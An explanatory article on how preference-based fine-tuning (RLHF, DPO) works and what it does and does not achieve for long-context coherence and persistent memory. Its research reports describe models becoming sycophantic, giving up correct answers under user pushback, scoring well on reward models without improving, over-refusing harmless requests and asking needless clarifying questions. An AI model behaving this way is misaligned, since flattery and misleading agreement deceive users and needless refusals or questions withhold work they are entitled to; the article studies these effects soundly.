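# What preference-based fine-tuning does and does not do for coherence over long contexts and for persistent memory in language models

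## How is a language model turned into an assistant, and where can it hold information?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out requests, by training it further. Much of this training is preference-based fine-tuning, which relies on judgements that one reply is better than another. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Raters mostly look at one reply at a time, but assistants process inputs as long as several novels, work through conversations of a hundred messages and, in many products, carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next.

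Take a user who mentions a peanut allergy in the third message of a conversation. In message 80 the same user asks for a noodle recipe. A month later the user opens a new conversation and asks what to cook for dinner. The recipe in message 80 should contain no peanuts, which is a matter of long-context coherence: staying accurate, consistent and true to earlier instructions as the input or conversation grows. The dinner suggestion should contain none either, and that takes persistent memory, meaning information from one session that remains available in later sessions, where the user can still correct or delete it. (A session is one conversation, after which the application normally clears the context.)

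If the assistant fails at either point, preference training may have damaged an ability the model already had, or failed to add one that it could have added. The ability may also be one that no preference training could add. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what each stage of training changes and where in the system a fact like an allergy can be stored.

### From predicting text to following requests

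A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage of T tokens is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds, and they do not change in ordinary use.

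Anything else the model can draw on has to be in the context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens the window to working memory, as opposed to the text used in training. Both the input and the reply count towards the window. The limit is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models.

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model of this kind, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web-page clutter. Given a question about the capital of France, such a model might produce more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Both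 outputs are sensible continuations of web text.

Instruction tuning fixes this by using the same training objective on different data. The developer collects example requests with good replies and puts them in a fixed format that marks each message as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The developer computes the training error only on the tokens of the replies, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask. When an example has several turns (a turn is one message and its reply), some developers include every assistant reply in the error and others only the last. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe most later ones extend, used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most written by other models.

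A model tuned in this way processes the allergy conversation as one long sequence of tokens with role markers in it. At message 80 it is still continuing the text, as it did before tuning, but the probable continuation is now an assistant's reply.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Instruction tuning shows the model one reply per request and trains it to imitate that reply token by token. Preference data adds information that instruction tuning lacks about which replies are worse. In the procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the developer collects many prompts with two answers each, and human raters mark the answer they prefer.

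Raters do not have to write anything, which is a good part of the method's appeal, since it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, the resulting signal is coarse. Some projects have had raters grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grade to a win or loss for training. The winning answer may also be incorrect, since it only has to beat the alternative. The preferences now often don't come from humans. Lambert describes how the developers of OLMo 3, a fully open model, built preference pairs by taking the winning reply from a large Qwen model and the losing reply from a very small one, on the theory that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two.

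In RLHF the next step is to fit a reward model, which gives a reply a score meant to predict human preference. The developer usually starts from the instruction-tuned model and adds a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the reply into a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

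Suppose two noodle recipes, A and B, score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2 by itself doesn't mean that a recipe is good.

To fit the reward model, the developer minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. If the rater chose A, this loss is 0.31 (using natural logarithms). If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together and, if other pairs agree, reverses their order. The reward model combines the judgements of many raters on many prompts into one function, and nothing in that function refers to the person who will later use the assistant.

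### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer can let the language model practise. It writes replies to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

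Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the model's reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. E is the average over prompts and replies. The model in training is π, a probability distribution over replies, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the replies that π writes, and it equals zero when the two distributions are identical. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

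The penalty is needed because the reward model's score only approximates what people want. Without the penalty, optimisation will find replies that score well but that nobody would like. Keeping close to π₀ also protects what the model learned earlier.

For any given scores, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, takes the starting model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more the probabilities shift toward higher-scoring replies. If only the two noodle recipes are possible and the starting model writes each half of the time, then with β at 5 the best model writes recipe A, which has the higher score, 55% of the time. With β at 0.5 the share is 88%, and with β at 0.1 it is above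 99.99%.

The formula does not limit the length of x, which could be the single line "Suggest a noodle recipe" or the 79 messages that came before the request. In the standard form of training, though, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, with one score for the whole reply. The next prompt comes from the dataset and does not depend on what the model has just written.

### The shortcut: direct preference optimization

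RLHF needs a second model and a reinforcement learning system that keeps generating and scoring new text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without both. Its derivation starts from the exact solution above and turns it round to give the score in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can report directly. Put into the loss for fitting a reward model, it gives the DPO loss:

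L = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

A is now the reply the rater chose and B is the one the rater rejected. The other symbols keep their meanings, and training minimises the average of L over all pairs. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable a reply has become since training began. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

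DPO's training objective depends only on the gap between A and B, so it can lower the probability of both replies as long as it lowers the rejected one further. This often happens in practice, and some probability moves to text that appears in neither reply. Researchers do not yet understand well how much harm this does. DPO also learns from pairs fixed in advance, whereas reinforcement learning scores what the model currently writes. Lambert interprets the comparisons published so far as showing that DPO performs slightly worse. Developers still use it widely because it is simple and takes relatively little compute, and because the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

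### Rewards that need no rater

Current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks instead of preferences. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, a program looks for 77 in the final answer and returns 1 or 0. If the task is to write code, the program runs tests on it. With these checks, a reward model is optional. Because the checks are harder to exploit than a learned score, many developers drop the KL penalty and let the model move further from its starting point, and they may train on the same problems hundreds of times. This training produces "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

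The order of preference training and training with verifiable rewards varies between recipes. The recipes for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, both of which feature in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), run instruction tuning first, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has eight stages and reverses the order. It starts with instruction tuning, followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, and then three on tool use. RLHF comes last, for open-ended qualities that no strict check can score.

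This mixture makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure. When a finished assistant overlooks the allergy in message 80, the failure alone does not show which stage caused it, or whether any stage did. Finding out requires comparing versions of the same model from before and after the stage in question.

### Three places for a fact

All the training described so far, including preference training, stores information in the model's weights. A running assistant has two other places to keep information, which behave very differently.

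Only the developer writes to the weights, by training, and the information in them lasts as long as the developer keeps that version of the model in service. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, calls this knowledge parametric memory and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. A fact in the weights is hard to erase because it has no separate entry that anyone could find and delete. The developer has to train the model further, or go back to an earlier copy and train again without the offending data. A user's words can reach the weights only if the developer trains on them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. An allergy mentioned in such a chat would be one detail in a vast training set, with nothing to tie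 it to the user's account.

The context window fills up as the conversation goes on. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies, the developer's standing instructions and any results that tools return. According to Anthropic, the interface through which programs normally reach Claude is stateless, so the application has to keep the transcript and send all of it again with every request. Between message 79 and message 80, then, the model need not be holding any of the conversation. A beta feature keeps the conversation on the server, but lets it expire five minutes after the last request.

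The application clears the window by starting a new session. Text can also drop out earlier. Some chat applications discard the oldest messages when space runs short, and message 3 would be among the first removed. Others use compaction, in which the model replaces the conversation with a summary that may or may not mention the allergy. The user cannot remove a message by typing another one. "Ignore what I said about peanuts" leaves message 3 in place and adds a second statement, so the model receives both as input.

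The remaining place is an external store, such as files, a database or a list of notes outside the model. Users, the application and the model can all write to it, though the model does so indirectly. Anthropic notes that with Claude's memory tool, the model only requests that a file be written or read, and the developer's application carries out the request and decides where the data is stored. The contents last until somebody removes them or the software revises them. In ChatGPT, for instance, saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details that the system draws from past chats can change over time with what OpenAI calls "more helpful to remember".

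Of the three, only the external store holds separate items that a user can inspect, correct and delete. If a test later rules out the peanut allergy, the user can change one line. Removing a fact completely can take more than one deletion, because it may be stored in several places. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a memory that the system saved from it, so OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory, the chat in which they first mentioned it, and any other source that contains it. The transcripts are also a store, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that saved chats remain until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them. Once a user deletes a chat, the company schedules it for permanent erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats no longer linked to the account.

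A stored note affects a reply only when the software copies it into the context window. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the company's coding assistant starts every session with a fresh window, and that knowledge carries over through files the user or the model wrote earlier.

### Coherence without memory, and memory without coherence

At message 80, the allergy is almost certainly still in the context window. If messages average 300 tokens, eighty of them total 24,000 tokens, or 2.4% of a million-token window. An assistant that suggests peanut noodles at this point has failed to use information in its window, which is a failure of coherence that a bigger window would not help.

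Suppose the assistant passes this test every time, in conversations of any length, but its application has no external store. When the user opens a new conversation a month later, the window contains a request for dinner ideas and nothing about peanuts, so the model may suggest satay. It has made no error with the information it received. Improving how it handles long conversations would not change the outcome, because the system is already coherent but has no persistent memory.

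Memory can also work when coherence fails. An application saves the note "peanut allergy" after message 3 but places it only at the top of new conversations. Later in the original conversation, the only mention of the allergy is 77 messages back, and the model overlooks it. In a new conversation a month later, the note is a few lines above the request, and the model suggests something safe.

The two cases differ in whether the fact is already in the text that the model receives or something outside the model has to fetch it. If the user goes back to the old conversation and types message 81 there, the application loads the saved transcript into the window, so the test is again one of coherence, however much time has passed.

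Preference training affects coherence over long contexts more directly than persistent memory. It changes the weights, so it can improve or worsen how a model uses message 3 when responding to message 80. It can also affect whether the model issues a request to save a note, and how well it uses a note that the application has put in the window. But the training ended before this user's first message, so the model has to get information about the user's allergy from another source.

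## What has preference-based fine-tuning achieved?

OpenAI's InstructGPT study provided the first broad evidence that preference training makes a language model a better assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied instruction tuning and then RLHF to GPT-3, a text predictor with 175 billion weights, and to versions with 6 billion and 1.3 billion weights. This let them compare the benefit of the training with the benefit of size.

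### The InstructGPT experiment

The judgements came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through two outside firms after a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. Four replies yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the reward model was trained on between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each prompt. When several did, they agreed about 73% of the time.

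Contractors then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Some of that gain came from instruction tuning. A comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had instruction tuning but no preference training is a fairer measure of the preference stage, and raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly, so InstructGPT had learned more than its own raters' tastes. Training it took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

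The results on truthfulness are more mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. The improvements are described in the results section as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The improvement was clearer on tasks such as summarising, where the reply should use only the text in the prompt. On these tasks, the share of replies with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. This result is the closest to long-context coherence because it measures whether a model sticks to the text in its context window, although the prompts were short.

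InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful reply. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. The training had made the model more likely to follow instructions, including harmful ones. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, and it left teaching the model to refuse requests for later work.

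### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores below GPT-3's on SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Because SQuAD and DROP test the use of text in the prompt, these results are an early measurement of preference training damaging a model's use of its context, over passages about a paragraph long.

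The remedy was to keep some pretraining going. The researchers added a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from the pretraining data and γ sets the term's weight. The change reduced the drop in score on every test. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β instead, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

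Researchers are still trying to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that can follow alignment. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the average score on a set of general tests before alignment, minus the average afterwards. An average can obscure large changes on individual tests. A table in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows that increasing the strength of alignment in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model lowered its score on grade-school maths from 82 to 66 but raised its TruthfulQA score from 56 to 61. The same change lowered the maths score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by only two points.

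*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists other drawbacks reported in recent work, including less varied output and confidence that matches accuracy less well. The objective itself causes some of the loss of variety, as the noodle example showed for small values of β.

### What each stage adds

Developers of leading models rarely release the versions from between training stages. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) are open recipes that do, and both report scores after instruction tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that relies mainly on verifiable rewards. Models built or labelled most of the preference pairs, so the scores measure the effect of learning from pairs but don't show how much human raters contribute. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-weight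 Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without writing out long reasoning first. The two recipes use different test settings, so scores are comparable only within a recipe.

| Test | Tülu 3: instruction tuning | Tülu 3: after DPO | Tülu 3: final | OLMo 3: instruction tuning | OLMo 3: after DPO | OLMo 3: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
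| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The biggest relative gain is in chat, where DPO at least roughly doubles the score. Chat is also the test most like the training, because AlpacaEval uses another model to pick the better of two replies. The gain holds at larger sizes, with Tülu 3's chat score rising from 26.3 to 49.6 at 70 billion parameters and from 30.4 to 49.8 at 405 billion.

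Training on preference pairs with DPO has had mixed effects on precise instruction following, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. DPO added eight points to the small Tülu 3's score but only half a point to the 70-billion-weight version's. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, the score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 88.2 after reinforcement learning. This skill suits verifiable rewards because a program can check whether a reply has three paragraphs.

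Models appear to learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from instruction tuning on examples of refusals. The 70-billion-weight Tülu 3 averaged 94.4 on six safety tests right after instruction tuning, while Hermes 3, which another developer made from the same pretrained Llama model, scored 57.9. DPO then lowered Tülu 3's average to 89.0. OLMo 3 Think's safety score instead rose slightly at each stage, from 65.8 to 70.7. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), small amounts of safety data improve refusals with little downside, but too much makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

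Scores from successive stages can't fully separate the effect of the preferences from that of extra training. *Olmo 3* addresses this by training the same instruction-tuned model in two separate ways. The model started with an average score of 70.3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Imitating the large Qwen model's winning replies lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same replies, each paired with the small Qwen model's losing one, raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from the difference between winning and losing replies, even though the winning replies were no longer good enough to imitate.

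In a second comparison, the last two stages were partly interchangeable. The model averaged 70.1 after instruction tuning, 72.7 after adding only DPO, 71.9 after adding only verifiable rewards, and 74.1 after adding both in sequence. These are single runs, so the gap between DPO alone and verifiable rewards alone may mean little.

### Does the training add abilities or select them?

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. The paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its main evidence was that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. Others have obtained good results by changing under 1% of a model's weights, or by writing a careful prompt without changing any weights.

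Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program must contain whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the best they found.

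The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 90 words of plain text, raised the largest OLMo 3 model's score to 72.2%. The best scores on following checkable instructions took a larger program, about 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) argue that the hypothesis is incomplete because performance keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that whether it holds depends on the target score. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, takes the largest OLMo 3 to 78.4% in maths, but going well beyond that may require far more information. They therefore defend the hypothesis for good performance but leave open whether it holds for the best performance,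 which is a large concession. In their measurements, post-training raised the best maths score they could reach with SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of that rise may be because the post-training data included material for the same test.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) also points out that the training method alone does not determine whether a capability is created or only elicited. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model may only amplify behaviour the model already had. The exact solution for π* illustrates the second case, because a reply with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability under π*.

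Suppose the starting model writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts and a particular wrong one nearly every time. By the formula, the two become equally likely after training if the correct proof's score is higher by β · ln(10⁹), or about 20.7β, which is only 2.1 points when β is 0.1. But the formula assumes that training can find the correct proof. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model has written, and the model will probably never write a one-in-a-billion reply during training. DPO avoids this problem when another model supplies the winning reply.

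OLMo 3 offers some evidence that preference pairs can do more than make a model's occasional successes more frequent. Its developers let the model attempt each competition maths problem up to 32 times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. DPO raised this score too. If DPO had only made the model more consistent, its advantage over the instruction-tuned model should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew. But 32 attempts is not many, and the instruction-tuned model might have caught up if given a thousand.

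In the peanut allergy example, the dispute depends on whether a model ever takes message 3 into account before preference training. If it occasionally does, rewarding those replies could make them common. Otherwise, reinforcement learning has no such replies to reward, and somebody would have to supply examples.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five leading assistants they tested, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they also found that human raters in data collected by Anthropic were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed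 truth for agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, because it had become too flattering.

A slight bias among raters can make a model much more agreeable. Suppose that, other things being equal, raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then scores that reply 0.2 higher. If the starting model is agreeable half the time and β is 0.1, the best model under the objective multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or 7.4, and is agreeable 88% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) trace how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which training then turns into a stronger tendency to agree. They describe the earlier evidence as mostly observational and say it is hard to separate the effects of the reward from those of the training algorithm.

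Sycophancy can also arise without any visible bias in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a flat statement that the answer was wrong. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the later stage of training with verifiable rewards.

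The preference data contained no obvious cause. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded giving in. Winning replies endorsed the user's view slightly less often than losing ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). However, the large Qwen model that wrote many of the winning replies was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the small one that wrote the matching losing replies. After DPO on only the pairs from these two models, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies won, reduced this rate to 0.6%.

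DPO does not always make a model more sycophantic. The official Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic at the DPO stage. When the researchers rebuilt its pairs with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. A model can apparently pick up a trait from the general difference between the two models that wrote the responses, even when no single pair displays it. The researchers trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested only one objection per question, so the results may not hold for larger models or under repeated pressure.

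### Scoring well without being better

The KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the replies stop improving or get worse. This can happen because the reward model makes errors. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. Much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the contractors, which no reward model could remove.

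The resulting habits can look like good qualities taken too far. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had instructed contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters.

More commonly, preference pairs teach a model to be wordy as well as accurate. OLMo 3's developers built pairs of replies from a large and a small model, and in a fifth of them the preferred reply was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. They therefore removed chat and multi-turn pairs that differed by more than 100 tokens. Scores on maths tests fell, but in informal trials the team almost always preferred the shorter replies.

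The developers also found that scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, after which more data either did not help or lowered them. When they ran reinforcement learning only on instructions that could be checked automatically, the model followed such instructions better but its chat scores dropped. Mixing in other tasks, including some scored by a judging model, prevented the drop.

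Fitting new reward models during training does not guarantee a good result. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) tested repeated rounds of reward modelling and reinforcement learning in a small simulation where the true quality was known. With a small reward model, training ended far from the best achievable quality. A larger reward model helped, and so did keeping all the earlier data instead of only the most recent. It is uncertain whether these remedies work as well in full-sized language models.

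### Short prompts, one reply

Nearly all of these results come from short exchanges. Half of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were no longer than 64 tokens, and half of those in its test set were no longer than 49. The longest prompt in any of its datasets was 2,048 tokens. Each episode of reinforcement learning ended after one reply. The contractors who ranked replies could not see where a customer would use them.

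Later recipes have only partly changed this. About 4% of OLMo 3's preference pairs are multi-turn conversations, and the two versions of each differ only in the last reply. Its reasoning models are allowed to write up to 32,768 tokens in a test, but mostly in answer to a short question.

The peanut conversation reaches 24,000 tokens by message 80, nearly twelve times the length of the longest prompt in InstructGPT's data. InstructGPT's contractors therefore never had to check a recipe against an allergy the user had mentioned 23,000 tokens earlier.

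## Why might training on single replies leave long interactions uncovered?

A more general argument builds on the gap between InstructGPT's training prompts and an 80-message conversation. Preference training scores the next reply rather than the whole conversation, and the conversations in the training data are short. Adding longer ones would bring in unreliable scores, because raters and reward models judge long material poorly. If all this is right, nothing in the training constrains how a model behaves outside short exchanges.

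These premises matter for different failures. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in message 3, anyone who has read that message can see that a peanut recipe in message 80 is wrong as soon as the model writes it. Scoring single replies is enough to catch that mistake, provided that the data includes long conversations and the judge reads them properly. It isn't enough when the value of a reply depends on what the user does next.

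### Scoring a reply or a conversation

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, describe RLHF as generally limited to single replies. Leaving out the KL penalty, the usual objective is

E[r(x, y)]

which scores a single reply, y, however long the prompt x is. For the speech model in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the reward model receives the whole dialogue so far, but it still compares one new reply with one reference reply.

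A whole-conversation objective has the model keep going:

E[R(u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, u_K, y_K)]

Here u_k is the user's kth message, y_k is the model's kth reply, and R is a score for the finished conversation of K turns. The user's second message now depends on the model's first reply, so the first reply can raise R by drawing out information or lower it by causing confusion.

Suppose a user asks for a dinner party menu. The model can guess at one immediately or first ask whether any guest has an allergy. In this made-up example, a rater gives the guessed menu 0.6 and the question 0.4, because a menu looks more useful than a question. But the guessed menu includes satay and one guest can't eat peanuts, so the model has to fix the menu in the next exchange, which scores only 0.3. If the model asks first, it can then write a menu that suits everyone, which scores 0.9.

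| First reply | Score now | Score later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a menu | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask about allergies | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Training on single replies favours guessing, while training on the total score favours asking. If the later score is weighted by γ, asking still scores higher when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.3γ, which holds for any γ above one third. Suppose the starting model guesses half the time and asks half the time, and β is 0.1. By the exact solution for π*, the best model guesses 88% of the time under the single-reply score and asks 98% of the time under the total.

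*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this conflict. A user wanted a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, assuming the user wanted lower-case text with common words removed. Another asked about such choices first. A language model scoring the two replies for helpfulness rated the immediate code higher. A score that included the next two or three turns strongly favored the questions, which led to code that passed every test.

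Wu and colleagues computed the longer-range score by having GPT-4o mini play the user and continue the conversation from each candidate reply. The reward combined task success, a length penalty and a rating of how engaging the exchange was. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these rewards, then had 201 people write documents with either the trained model or a version without this training. The training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

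The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained of having to repeat information, a failure of coherence that rewarding questions could make more common.

### Preferences between whole conversations

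Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that a chatbot should usually answer directly, but that asking the user a question may be better when it lacks information. A rater who sees only one turn has little chance of telling which is better, because that depends on how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. They instead compared finished conversations, using the first method for this setting with mathematical guarantees.

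In this method, multi-turn preference optimization, the model holds two conversations from the same starting point. A preference model then estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other. It assigns no score to either conversation, so it can represent preferences that no score could, such as a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the aim is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Each update changes the probability of reply y, given the conversation so far, x:

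π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(αη) · π_t(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y))

The first two factors keep the new model close to the starting model, π₀, and the current one, π_t. The last factor raises the probability of replies that lead to winning conversations. Q(x, y) is the chance that a conversation continuing from y will beat a fresh one by the current model, minus a penalty of strength α for moving away from π₀. The step size is η.

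Lang and colleagues prove that repeated updates approach the equilibrium, but the guarantee weakens as conversations get longer. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every possible state of the conversation, and a neural network only approximates such a table.

They tested the neural version on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explained a topic to a student model and Gemini Ultra judged which lesson was better. A teacher that learned from whole lessons beat one that learned from single replies through ordinary RLHF more than 90% of the time when the teachers had 3 billion weights, and 72% of the time when they had 770 million. The judge that labelled single replies was told to consider each reply's effect on the whole lesson, but this didn't make up for not seeing the outcome.

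Some of the advantage came from the new algorithm, not the whole-lesson feedback. RLHF with whole-lesson comparisons beat RLHF with single-reply comparisons 82% of the time with the larger model, but only 55% with the smaller one. No human judged the lessons, and both models are tiny by current standards.

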